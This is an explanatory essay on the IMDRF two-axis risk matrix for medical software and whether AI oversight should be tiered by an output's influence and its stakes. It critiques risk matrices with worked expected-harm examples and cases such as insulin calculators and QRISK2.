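# Scaling AI oversight to how far outputs drive consequential decisions

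## The two-axis risk matrix for medical software

The IMDRF risk matrix is a table that ranks medical software by how directly its output leads to action and how serious the patient's situation is. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators that publishes shared frameworks, issued it in September 2014. Image analysis that tells a doctor which kind of stroke a patient is having ranks at the top, while a program that stores blood pressure readings for a later appointment ranks at the bottom.

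Both measures also apply outside medicine. A credit score or a hiring recommendation influences a decision to some degree, and someone is harmed when it is wrong. Here, influence means how far an output determines the action that follows it, and stakes means how bad the result is if that action is wrong. The question is whether oversight of AI in general should rise with influence and stakes together, so that the heaviest duties fall only on systems that rank high on both. A regulator who answered yes would sort systems into tiers, or levels of oversight, each with its own duties, such as testing, outside review or monitoring. The medical matrix is the obvious place to look for evidence because regulators have had twelve years to work with it.

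### Software that does harm through information

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) defines SaMD as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease. A phone app can qualify, but the code inside a pacemaker cannot, because the pacemaker needs that code to do its job.

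Whether a program has a medical purpose depends on the use its developer states in labels, instructions and marketing. This is called its intended purpose, or intended use in US law. The formal definition refers to the "objective intent of the manufacturer", and IMDRF added that sales material may count as evidence of that intent. The same code can therefore be a medical device when one company sells it and an ordinary program when another does.

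Regulators already had ways to rank devices by risk. The trouble, as they explained in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), was that the existing rules largely concerned physical harm. Under those rules a device's risk depended on such things as whether it passed energy or substances into the body, how invasive it was, how close it came to sensitive organs and how long it stayed in use. A program that reads brain scans does none of this. If it mistakes a bleed for a clot, the injury comes later, when a doctor trusts the result and gives a clot-dissolving drug. (In a 2025 supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), the regulators call such dangers information-related hazards.)

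Software also differs from hardware in that developers change it often, users may not install the updates, and copies spread beyond the maker's control. Gaffney (2014), in *IMDRF Proposes Framework for Regulating Device Software, Auditing Organizations*, quoted the forum's earlier concern that existing controls "can have limited applicability" when software is developed, distributed and accessed over the internet.

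The matrix appears in the 2014 document, known as N12. Bakul Patel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chaired the working group that wrote it. According to the National Law Review, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden took part, along with industry associations and representatives of some companies. The makers of the products were therefore involved in developing the scheme from the start.

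### The two axes and the nine cells

The IMDRF working group called its first axis the "significance of the information" that the software provides for a healthcare decision, and defined three levels of it.

At the highest level, the output is used to treat or diagnose, and someone will act on it immediately or in the near term. This level covers software that provides therapy through another device, a medicine or some other means, and software that diagnoses, screens for or detects a disease.

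One level down, the output drives clinical management. It guides the next test or treatment by helping with treatment or diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency, or detecting early signs of disease.

At the lowest level, the output informs clinical management. It sets out options or gathers relevant facts, and it triggers no immediate or near-term action.

Two of IMDRF's examples, both for skin lesions that may be cancer, have the same stakes and differ only on this axis. One program maps a lesion's growth pattern and identifies it as malignant or benign, which counts as diagnosis. The other takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a healthcare provider uses to make the diagnosis, which counts as driving clinical management. The working group put the first program one category higher.

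The second axis is the state of the patient's healthcare situation or condition, which can be critical, serious or non-serious. These labels mostly reflect how urgent and how reversible the harm is, but IMDRF also included other factors, including patients' fragility and users' training. The two axes form a grid of nine cells, which are grouped into four categories, with Category IV the highest.

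| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

If each axis is scored from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), the category is the sum of the two scores minus 2. The exception is the bottom right cell, which would be zero but is assigned to Category I. One odd result is that software that diagnoses a non-serious condition shares Category II with software that merely informs care in a life-threatening one. IMDRF did not publish this formula, and the working group described the categories only as ranks relative to each other, so Category IV does not mean twice the risk of Category II.

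The stroke software shows how the matrix is applied. The program analyses images of the patient to tell whether a stroke comes from a blocked blood vessel or a bleeding one. Doctors will use the answer at once to choose a treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug or a procedure that restores blood flow, so the output's significance is classed as treating or diagnosing. The patient is fragile, the condition threatens life, treatment may be a major intervention, and time is short, all of which point to a critical situation. Together, these two ratings place the software in Category IV, which IMDRF labels "very high impact".

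The blood pressure software stores past readings for a healthcare provider to look at later. It prompts no near-term action, so its role on the first axis is to inform. On the second axis, IMDRF rated the situation serious rather than critical, reasoning that urgent treatment is not normally needed to prevent death or lasting disability. Together, these ratings put the software in Category I. The low rank comes from the first axis at least as much as from the second. The same storage function would be in Category II if it were used for critical situations, and the software would be in Category III if it used the readings to diagnose a serious condition.

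Not all of the examples fit their cells neatly. One program predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease so that doctors can plan prevention. IMDRF placed it in Category II under the criterion for software that informs care in a critical situation. But the accompanying explanation says the software detects early signs of disease, which fits the definition of driving care, and that the condition is not normally time critical, which makes the situation serious rather than critical. A program that predicts migraine has a similar mismatch, with a criterion for driving care and an explanation worded for informing it. In both cases the two readings happen to lead to the same category. But IMDRF mixed up the levels even though it wrote the definitions and was applying them to one-sentence descriptions it had chosen itself. A developer with a complicated product and a commercial interest in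 the answer is unlikely to find it easier to apply them correctly.

### Rules for placing a product

The developer chooses the cell by writing what IMDRF calls a definition statement. Part A states the significance of the information (treat or diagnose, drive, or inform), and Part B states the situation (critical, serious or non-serious). Only these two parts set the category. Part C describes the software's core functions to help the developer manage later changes.

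IMDRF wanted the statement to be "clear and strong", and its first categorization principle is that the category relies on an accurate and complete statement. None of the principles provides for checking the statement against how people use the product. The matrix therefore measures declared influence, meaning the influence the developer says the output is meant to have. Actual influence, which is how much the output changes what people or machines do, may be higher or lower.

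When a developer claims several uses for one program, the highest category among them applies. IMDRF gives the example of a program that combines several laboratory tests to recommend diagnoses for kidney function, cardiac risk and anemia. Some of those conditions are serious and others may not be, and the program goes into Category II because of the serious ones. Without this rule, a developer could add a trivial use to a grave one and argue for the lower category.

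In August 2014, a month before the rule was published, Patel (2014) presented a broader version in the slides *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*. That version also covered products giving "information of varying significance". The published rule mentions only products that span several situations or conditions, so developers must infer that it also covers a program that informs one decision and makes a diagnosis in another.

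When an update alters the definition statement, the developer must recategorize the product under the new statement. IMDRF also expects developers to assess whether each change affects the category. Changes that might do so include a modified algorithm that affects the diagnosis, a new feature, or a different way of displaying data that might lead a doctor to treat the patient differently. But since only a change in the statement triggers recategorization, the rule does not move an unchanged product to a higher cell if doctors gradually come to rely on it more than its maker said they should.

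Under another rule, software keeps its own category when it connects to other software or to hardware devices, or serves as a module in a larger system. Developers therefore do not have to answer for products that other companies attach, and nobody using the matrix has to rank the assembled system as a whole.

### A ranking without duties

The matrix is not a regulatory classification. IMDRF stated several times in N12 that the framework does not replace national classification schemes or imply that they will converge, and that regulators would need to do more work before using it for regulatory purposes. The categories also do not imply any particular controls. The working group compared them to laser protection classes, which identify a level and leave others to decide how to respond.

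The first draft did include duties. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014), a set of slides from March, carries the title "Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Controls" and lists what an outside body or a regulator should verify for each type of software. Every type would need outside verification of its risk management and labelling. The top two types would also need it for clinical safety and performance, and only the top type would need it for clinical effectiveness. The draft also set a stricter test for the highest level of influence, reserving it for software that provides the primary or only information, the "sole determinant", for treating or diagnosing.

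A two-month consultation drew more than 700 comments from regulators, trade associations and others, and Patel credited that feedback with the main revisions. The section on recommended controls and oversight became a section of "considerations" for developers, the numbering was reversed so that IV became the highest category, and a new appendix explained how the categories relate to regulatory classification. The same working group returned to oversight in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), on clinical evaluation, where it wrote that the level of evaluation and independent review should match the risk of the software, and referred readers to N12 for that risk. It repeated there that its documents "are not regulations". National regulators have had to decide for themselves what a category requires, and all twelve of the forum's members now report that they follow N12 fully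 or in part, according to IMDRF (2026).

N12 also leaves out software that drives or controls a hardware medical device. This excludes the program that runs an infusion pump's motor and the program that adjusts a pacemaker in a closed loop. Planning software that works out settings for a radiotherapy machine is included, in Category III. The test is whether the hardware needs the software to serve its medical purpose, not whether a person stands between the output and the patient. The definition of treating even includes software that delivers therapy through other devices. But the exclusion still removes some of the most automatic products in medicine, so a table meant to rank influence covers few of the cases in which influence is total. A chart in Patel's slides places closed-loop interventions with "no clinical intermediary" among the software that belongs to hardware devices, outside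 the scale of the four types. Those products fall under the ordinary device rules, which suited embedded software well enough.

### What the category ignores

Before settling on two axes, the working group listed sixteen things that can make medical software more or less dangerous. The type of disease, its progression and the fragility of the patient found their way into the situation axis, and the influence of the output became the significance axis. Most of the rest stayed out of the category:

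- how much the user relies on the output, and whether the user can spot an error in it
- how usable the software is, and how transparent its inputs, outputs and methods are
- how strong the clinical evidence is, how mature the clinical basis is, and how specific the output is known to be
- how complex the underlying clinical model is
- how much benefit the output brings over the existing baseline
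- what platform the software runs on, and how the developer distributes it

IMDRF called such factors "still important" but left them for developers to consider during design and use. It excluded them for a practical reason: the working group wanted to base the category on the statement of intended use, and only some of the sixteen factors can be determined from that statement. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* describes the result as an essentially consequentialist approach that abstracts risk to two factors. A simple formula and an opaque neural network with identical definition statements therefore get the same category.

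This is defensible for most of the list, because a regulator can demand better evidence or a clearer screen within any category. User reliance and the ability to spot errors are harder to set aside, because they directly affect how much influence the software has. A recommendation that a doctor checks against the scan has less effect on the patient than the same recommendation accepted without checking. Elsewhere in N12, the working group warned that users who lack the skill to operate the software, or who grow used to it and rely on it too much, may stop questioning inaccurate results. In the situation axis, it also defined serious and non-serious conditions on the assumption that slower or milder disease gives the user a chance to notice a bad recommendation, but a developer's written statement cannot establish whether users do notice.

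## The argument for tiering by influence and stakes

The matrix's two axes are easy to read off a developer's statement of intended use, but convenience does not explain why a regulator should look hardest at products that rank high on both. The argument for doing so, in medicine or anywhere else, runs as follows:

1. Oversight is scarce and costly.
2. It should go where expected harm is greatest.
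3. Expected harm rises with the stakes, and with the chance that a wrong output changes the action someone takes.
4. Regulators can judge both before a product's release.
5. So influence and stakes together should set the tier.

All four premises are plausible, though some are much weaker than others. The conclusion also has a gap, because a regulator could know that influence and stakes both matter and still not know how to combine them.

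### Where scarce oversight should go

Reviewers who spend time on a blood pressure log have less time for stroke software. Review also burdens developers with tests, paperwork and delay, and patients wait longer for products that might help them. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) states the usual policy response, which is to aim regulation at the activities that pose the highest risk and so reduce the burden on everything else. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), the European Commission likewise wanted the regulatory burden to be proportionate to risk when it proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

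The shortage of reviewers is partly a political choice, since a government could hire more or charge developers to fund them. But a bigger budget would not remove the burden of oversight on developers and patients, and the argument for tiering holds as long as overseeing harmless products imposes some burden.

A harder problem is that leaving a product in a low tier is also a decision about it. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when regulators define "high-risk" applications, they treat all the others as acceptable. They have to weigh the error of burdening a harmless system against that of letting a harmful one through, and efficiency alone cannot settle which is worse. The paper also cites the legal scholar Gellert, who argues that the precautionary principle behind other European risk rules would bring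 lower risks into scope as well. This is a good reason to keep a light duty in the bottom tier, such as registration or incident reporting, which a regulator can do without giving up tiers.

The second premise is loosely worded, because oversight should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where harm is greatest. If a review would prevent 5 of the 100 injuries one product causes a year, but 20 of the 40 caused by another, the reviewer should choose the second product. Cox (2008) makes the general point in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the categories in a risk matrix cannot be the basis for allocating resources effectively to countermeasures. However, regulators seldom know in advance what a review will find, and no review can prevent more harm than a product would cause, so expected harm is a reasonable first screen.

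Tiering is less suited to rights. Some uses of AI raise the question of whether anyone may restrict a fundamental right for that purpose at all, and a regulator cannot settle that by weighing it against reviewers' hours. A ban may suit such cases better than a high tier. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) describes a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission that includes both, with five levels running from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. The commission judged the potential for harm by likelihood and severity.

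### A formula for expected harm

The third premise is easiest to test as a formula:

*expected harm per use = chance of error × chance that the error changes the action × severity*

Suppose a program is wrong in 2% of uses, doctors act on half of the wrong outputs, and each such action keeps a patient in hospital for ten extra days. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10, or a tenth of a day per use, so 100,000 uses a year would add 10,000 days in hospital.

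Severity corresponds to stakes, and the chance that an error changes the action is close to what influence means. With the other terms held fixed, the premise follows from arithmetic. Because the terms multiply, an AI product with almost no influence does almost no harm even when the stakes are enormous, and raising influence adds the most harm where the stakes are high.

A program can have a large influence on care even if its errors have much less. For example, a doctor might follow 95% of its correct outputs but only half of its wrong ones, because they catch the rest. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

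The other terms may also change with influence. Developers have good reason to let software act alone only when it is accurate, so error rates may fall as influence rises. Suppose two programs have the same stakes. One makes diagnoses and is wrong 1% of the time, and users act on 90% of its errors. The other only informs and is wrong 20% of the time, and its errors change the action in 10% of cases. The informing program does more than twice as much harm per use (0.02 against 0.009, before multiplying by severity), yet it ranks two levels lower on influence. Cox found a related problem in tables that cross frequency with severity. When the two are negatively correlated, the tables can be "worse than useless", meaning that they lead to worse decisions than chance would.

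### What regulators can know before release

Stakes are easier to judge in advance than influence, because a stroke is dangerous whoever makes the software. But Cox argues that nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users of a risk matrix may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Unclear borders between levels matter more when the choice of level affects costs. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from ISO 26262, a car safety standard. Carmakers score a hazard for severity, exposure (how often drivers meet the situation) and controllability, then add the scores to find the tier. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which level applies to a situation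 that drivers meet six times a year, yet dropping from the highest tier to the one below can halve development effort.

Influence is harder to judge than stakes because it depends on people who have not yet used the product. A regulator can only estimate it from the product's design and stated role, and should expect to correct some estimates later.

There is a good case for judging an AI system's risks in advance where harm is irreversible or hard to trace, even if the judgment is rough. The alternative is to wait for harm and hold someone liable. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) notes that societies have usually regulated technology only after it arrived, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. Liability uses evidence that nobody has before release, but it comes after the injury, and a patient harmed by a doctor's decision may never learn that software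 shaped it.

### The missing error rate and number of uses

The matrix omits two of the four terms in total harm, the error rate and the number of uses. There is a much better case for omitting the error rate than for omitting the number of uses.

In its 2025 supplement, IMDRF reported no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. It suggested setting that probability to 1 and, where possible, using other factors to estimate the chance of harm. With the chance of error at 1, the formula for harm per use reduces to influence times severity, the two axes of the matrix. IMDRF also advises developers to categorize software before they add risk controls, so that the category reflects the danger without those controls.

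American military engineers reached much the same position by another route. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for defence equipment, calls the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. It therefore crosses severity with the degree of control that software has over hardware, from "autonomous" down to "no safety impact". Each cell yields an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work:

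- At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design.
- Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

If a programme skips the work at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. A manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The standard states that this matrix "is not an assessment of risk".

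That is also the best defence of the medical matrix. A tier can set how much checking a product needs before anyone knows how often it fails. If a low error rate could lower the tier, developers would cite the rate to avoid the tests needed to establish it. But this defence weakens with time. Once a program has been in use for ten years and its errors are on record, treating its failure as certain ignores good evidence.

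Leaving out the number of uses is harder to justify, because developers forecast sales before release and can often count uses afterwards. N12 does consider scale in one respect, because effects on public health can make a situation critical, and IMDRF put software that screens for pandemic outbreaks in Category IV. But an ordinary diagnostic program gets the same category whether it serves ten patients or ten million. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* treats scale more directly, proposing a "liability matrix" with deployment frequency as one of its two dimensions.

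There is a moral reason to leave scale out of the tier for testing before release. Patients with a rare disease have as strong a claim to well-tested software as patients with a common one, and a tier that rose with sales would give those with the rare disease less protection. This reason does not apply to monitoring after release, where a regulator with few inspectors should give great weight to how many people a product reaches.

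### Adding scores when harm multiplies

A regulator who accepts all four premises still has to decide how to weigh influence against stakes. In the medical matrix, one step of influence counts as much as one step of stakes, because the category is in effect the sum of the two axis scores minus 2. Software that diagnoses a serious condition (3 + 2 − 2) and software that drives care in a critical situation (2 + 3 − 2) are therefore both in Category III.

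Adding steps can work even though the terms of the formula multiply, because if each step on a scale stands for a multiple, adding steps amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as with logarithms. Suppose every step on either axis made expected harm ten times greater. The matrix would then rank every cell correctly, with expected harm 100 times that of the lowest cell in all three Category II cells, 1,000 times in both Category III cells, and 10,000 times in Category IV.

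Problems arise when the steps are unequal. In the next table, each stakes step is assumed to multiply harm by 100 and each influence step by 3. The lowest cell is scored as 1, and error rates are assumed to be the same in every cell.

| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | 90,000 (IV) | 900 (III) | 9 (II) |
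| Drives clinical management | 30,000 (III) | 300 (II) | 3 (I) |
| Informs clinical management | 10,000 (II) | 100 (I) | 1 (I) |

Software that informs care in a critical situation scores 10,000 and falls in Category II. Software that treats a serious condition scores 900 but falls in Category III, so it would face heavier oversight while doing less than a tenth of the harm. Similarly, software that diagnoses a non-serious condition (9) falls in a higher category than software that informs care for a serious one (100). Scores within Category II range from 9 to 10,000.

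These numbers are invented, but the matrix can still rank cases correctly when one axis affects harm more than the other. If each step along an axis multiplies harm by a constant factor, the ranking is wrong only when one axis's factor exceeds the square of the other's. In this example, the stakes factor would have to exceed 9.

There is some reason to expect real products to cross that line. The middle term of the formula is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If wrong outputs at the "inform" level change the action one time in ten, wrong outputs at the top level can do so at most ten times as often. Severity has no such limit, and in this example a more than tenfold increase in stakes is enough to put the cells out of order. The gap between a curable illness and a death could easily be larger than that.

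A defender of the matrix could answer that IMDRF reserved "inform" for outputs that trigger no immediate or near-term action. This defense depends on how people treat information that nobody told them to act on. If they don't act on it in the near term, the chance at the bottom level is far below one in ten, the steps between influence levels are larger, and the ranking may hold.

A two-axis table does not have to weight its axes equally. In the Department of Defense's version, software whose failure could do only negligible harm gets index 4 whether it is autonomous or merely influential. Software with no safety impact gets index 5 even where the possible outcome is catastrophic, just as a zero for one factor in the formula makes the whole result zero. When the worst outcome of autonomous software falls from critical to marginal, the index rises from 1 to 3. IMDRF conceded in 2025 that some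 features of a product may affect its risk more than others. A regulator could keep both axes of the medical matrix and redraw the categories so that stakes count for more.

### The dispute over risk matrices

Critics have long complained that ordinary risk matrices, which combine a hazard's frequency and severity, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give identical ratings to very different risks, a flaw known as range compression.

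Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an older edition of the same American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top score for frequency, but the one-ounce spills count as negligible in severity, so that leak is rated medium while the ten-pound leak is rated high. Over a week, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds. The medical matrix is more exposed to this error because it has no frequency axis.

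Krisper also objects to adding ranks. Ranks such as school grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so their sum has no defined meaning. He proposes dropping matrices and estimating risks as numerical ranges that show the uncertainty.

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article for the oil and gas industry, summarizes research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They found that small changes to a company's category boundaries can greatly change how it ranks its risks. One typical scale put every loss above $20 million in the same class, so a $50 billion disaster would have scored no higher than a $20 million accident. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

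Most defenders of risk matrices favour improved versions. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, which better separate hazards whose risks differ by orders of magnitude. The British defence ministry's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, supports using them because they direct attention to where it will have most benefit.

Experimental evidence is thin. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about flood risks shown in a matrix or in text. Matrices did slightly better than text overall, but not in every comparison. The choice of labels made a bigger difference. In the second experiment, people who saw levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 15.1 out of 24, against 12.4 for those who saw the same levels numbered 1 to 5. IMDRF's evenly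 spaced numerals, I to IV, may mislead readers in the same way. Neither experiment tested whether using a matrix helps regulators protect people.

The critics' alternative of numerical ranges is weaker for unreleased software than for fuel leaks. Anyone can measure a leak, but the ranges for a new program would come largely from its developer, and a regulator might find them harder to challenge than a choice among three levels. The medical matrix also meets one of the minimum conditions that Krisper takes from Cox, that everything in the highest class should be riskier than everything in the lowest. If error rates are equal, Category IV is always riskier than the lowest category because it ranks highest on both axes. The reversals affect the middle of the table, where a regulator should treat the category as a starting point and reassess the stakes.

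### Stakes alone, one standard, or proven performance

Krafft, Zweig and König also favour a matrix for AI outside medicine. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, they use one to match accountability measures to different uses of automated decision systems, starting from the problems these systems create for the people they affect. But there are simpler ways to assign oversight.

A regulator could tier by stakes alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes two tiers based on the domain where a system will operate. In high-risk domains, it argues, human intervention is crucial and fully autonomous AI cannot be deployed safely. In low-risk domains, users can decide for themselves if they are given suitable disclaimers and information. The regulator then doesn't have to guess how users will respond to outputs. Tiering by stakes also ranks the cells in the invented example correctly,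 since every critical cell there scores above every serious one. But if each step up in influence or stakes multiplied the score by ten, it would wrongly place software that informs care in a critical situation (100) above software that treats a serious condition (1,000).

The proposal would be burdensome in practice, because a program that stores readings from intensive care would carry the same duties as one that chooses the treatment. Its developer would also gain nothing by limiting its role. The proposal still relies on influence, since its high tier requires keeping a human involved. On balance, there is a strong case for weighting stakes more heavily, but not for ignoring influence.

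A single standard for everyone would prevent disputes over which tier a product belongs in and remove the incentive to understate what it does. This suits duties that are cheap and useful everywhere, such as reporting serious incidents. For expensive duties, a single standard would either overburden a blood pressure log or be recklessly lax for stroke software.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) rejects uniform oversight after analysing 480 AI incidents. It proposes quarterly external audits for systems in the safety-failure and discrimination categories, and annual ones for lower-risk applications. But the evidence does not show that tiers work better. The proposal is based on how often each category broke the rules, which does not measure harm. The paper also projects that compliance with the EU's AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%, but this projection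 comes from 24 incidents that organisations had monitored internally, and organisations that monitor themselves may already be more careful.

The third rival would tier by evidence of performance, so that a system with a proven record earned lighter oversight. This would use the error rate, which the matrix ignores, and reward developers for building something that works. But someone has to check the evidence first, and the tier is supposed to determine how thorough that check is. *Beyond Benchmarks* adds that good results on standard tests are a poor basis for regulation, because AI systems may not generalize to conditions unlike those tests. Evidence of performance is more useful after release, when a regulator can relax or tighten the duties within a tier based on the errors a system makes in actual use. Tiers based on a model's capability or its developer's size are a separate proposal,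 aimed mainly at models that have no single stated use.

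## What counts as high stakes

Giving stakes more weight only helps if regulators can rate them well. The medical matrix rates them on three levels, which IMDRF defined in N12 by what good care would prevent:

- A situation is **critical** when accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration of a patient's health, or to mitigate an impact on public health.
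- It is **serious** when accurate diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or when timely intervention is important to mitigate long-term, irreversible consequences for a patient or for public health.
- It is **non-serious** when accurate diagnosis and treatment are important, but not critical, for mitigating such consequences.

Each level also comes with a list of typical features.

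| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Life-threatening, including incurable states | Moderate in progression, often curable | Slow and predictable; perhaps incurable, but manageable |
| Treatment | Major | Not major | Minor, normally noninvasive |
| Time to notice an error | Sometimes too short for the user to reflect on the output | Normally enough | Enough, because treatment is normally noninvasive |
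| Target population | Fragile, such as children | Not fragile | Not always patients |
| Users | Trained specialists | Trained specialists or lay users | Trained specialists or lay users |

IMDRF did not explain what to do when these features conflict. One of its examples is software that checks readings from sensors worn by elderly people with several chronic conditions, looks for a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection, and alerts their caregivers. IMDRF rated the situation serious, a level meant for people who are not fragile. If it had based the rating on fragility, the situation would have been critical and the software would have moved from Category I to Category II.

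### Time to notice an error

Time pressure can raise the stakes, because a patient who deteriorates within minutes may be beyond help by the time anyone discovers a mistake. It also leaves the doctor less time to catch the mistake before acting on it, but that effect counts toward influence rather than stakes.

IMDRF came close to this view in its 2025 supplement. It grouped the disease with the patients, and put the user, setting and timing under a separate heading, "context of use". It added that an output's timing and role in care together help describe the software's influence on a patient's treatment.

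The FDA takes a similar approach to clinical decision support software, which gives information or recommendations to people making decisions about a patient's care. Some of this software falls outside device regulation if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the agency now treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that such a review is possible. CITI Program, a training provider, links this to automation bias, which is worse in urgent settings and leads people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. However, the National Law Review found at least one passage in the guidance that still ties time pressure to a different condition, and Covington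 notes that the FDA has not explained which decisions count as time critical.

The medical matrix can count urgency twice. An urgent product may rate higher on influence, because the top level requires immediate or near-term action, and higher on the seriousness of the situation, because time pressure is one mark of a critical situation. The category in effect adds the two ratings.

### Insulin and tinnitus

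One program in N12 helps people with diabetes calculate an insulin dose from their carbohydrate intake, blood glucose before the meal and expected exercise. Another plays sounds to treat tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. Too much insulin can kill, while the wrong sound is unlikely to do lasting damage. Yet the insulin calculator is in Category II, below the tinnitus program in Category III.

IMDRF rated both situations serious, so the stakes axis did not separate the two products, though it should have. The difference comes entirely from influence. The calculator aids treatment, which counts as driving care, whereas the sound therapy is itself the treatment.

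The tinnitus rating looks too high, which is part of the problem. IMDRF's description refers to a "minor therapeutic intervention", which is a mark of the non-serious level. Rating tinnitus as non-serious would put the program in Category II, the same category as the calculator.

A deeper problem is that the insulin rating is based on the severity of the disease rather than of a dosing mistake. IMDRF reasoned that the condition does not normally need urgent treatment to prevent death or lasting disability. But an overdose creates a new emergency, so the patient's condition is only a rough guide to the harm a wrong output can do.

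In 2023, Insulet recalled the Android app for its Omnipod 5 insulin pump because it ignored a decimal point typed as the first character, so a user who entered ".2" units would see 2 units. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, people who confirmed the dose without noticing could receive 10 to 100 times what they intended. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. It covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no reported deaths. The app is outside N12's scope because it controls a pump, but a standalone calculator could show the same wrong dose, which a patient could then inject by hand.

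Standalone calculators had many faults too. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) tested 46 calculators for patients, found in app stores in August 2013. They judged that 31 risked recommending an inappropriate dose. Some treated a missing glucose reading as zero. Thirty-five relied on users to know to allow for insulin still active from an earlier dose, and only one app had no problems. The apps are too old to show how common such faults are now, but they were available just a year before IMDRF published its Category II rating.

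### Software for untrained users

Under N12's note to the serious level, software for a serious situation counts as software for a critical one if lay users operate it "without the support from specialized professionals". The calculator's users are patients, so if they have no such support, the situation becomes critical. The output still drives care, so the product moves up to Category III. IMDRF's explanation of the example does not mention the note.

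*Glycaemic control apps for diabetes* describes apps that advise on insulin doses as effectively recommending drug treatment without professional oversight. N12 does not define support, but this is the better reading, because the note is only useful if it covers the moment when an error could do harm. A developer could reply that people on insulin do have professional support, since a doctor or nurse usually helps set their treatment, but that person is not there to check the dose before dinner.

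Consistently applying the note produces another odd result. If a company sold the tinnitus program directly to the public, that situation would also become critical, and the program would be in Category IV with the stroke software. A phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper would be in Category IV too. To rank insulin above tinnitus, a regulator has to apply the note and also rate tinnitus as non-serious, because the note has no effect on non-serious conditions.

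The note also mixes influence with stakes, since untrained users are less likely to question a bad output. Users' training is also an unreliable guide to stakes. N12 lists specialist users as a mark of the critical level, but a lack of specialists can also make a situation critical. In its 2025 supplement, IMDRF compared two versions of a program that shows trends in heart failure, one for patients alone and one for patients and their clinicians. It concluded that a trained user does not always mean lower risk, because adding a clinician may reduce some hazards but also requires the developer to make the information clear to two different audiences.

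### Small harms, many people

The matrix does not include the number of users, so it can rank a program low even when small harms add up across many people. The following invented figures compare a Category I app that gives advice on hay fever with a Category IV program that reads stroke scans.

| | Hay fever advice | Stroke scans |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 50,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 1% | 1% |
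| Wrong outputs that change the action | 10% | 90% |
| People harmed | 50,000 | 18 |
| Loss per person | 1 day of symptoms | 5 years of healthy life (1,825 days) |
| Total loss | 50,000 days | 32,850 days |

Each use of the stroke program does more than 16,000 times as much expected harm as a use of the hay fever app, yet the app has the larger total. Whether the app's total is worse depends on how bad a day of sneezing is compared with a lost day of healthy life. If it is only a tenth as bad, the app's total falls to the equivalent of 5,000 lost days, and the stroke program is far worse. Even within medicine, regulators need a rate for converting between harms like these, and N12 does not supply one.

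Harm spread this thinly is also hard to detect. British family doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, much like a risk predictor that IMDRF placed in Category II. In 2016 the software company TPP found that the version in its records system had been miscalculating scores. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that the errors could go back to 2009 and involved about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices. Most of the errors were too small to change treatment, and the British device regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low. But a doctor would have little chance of noticing a pattern in 100 slightly wrong scores.

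QRISK2 also illustrates correlated error, in which every user of the same software is exposed to the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 100 patients a year and independently misjudge 1% of them. About 1,000 patients then get bad advice every year. If the doctors instead all rely on one program that has a 1% chance each year of a fault affecting every patient, the average is still 1,000 a year, but most years have no errors and about one year in 100 has 100,000.

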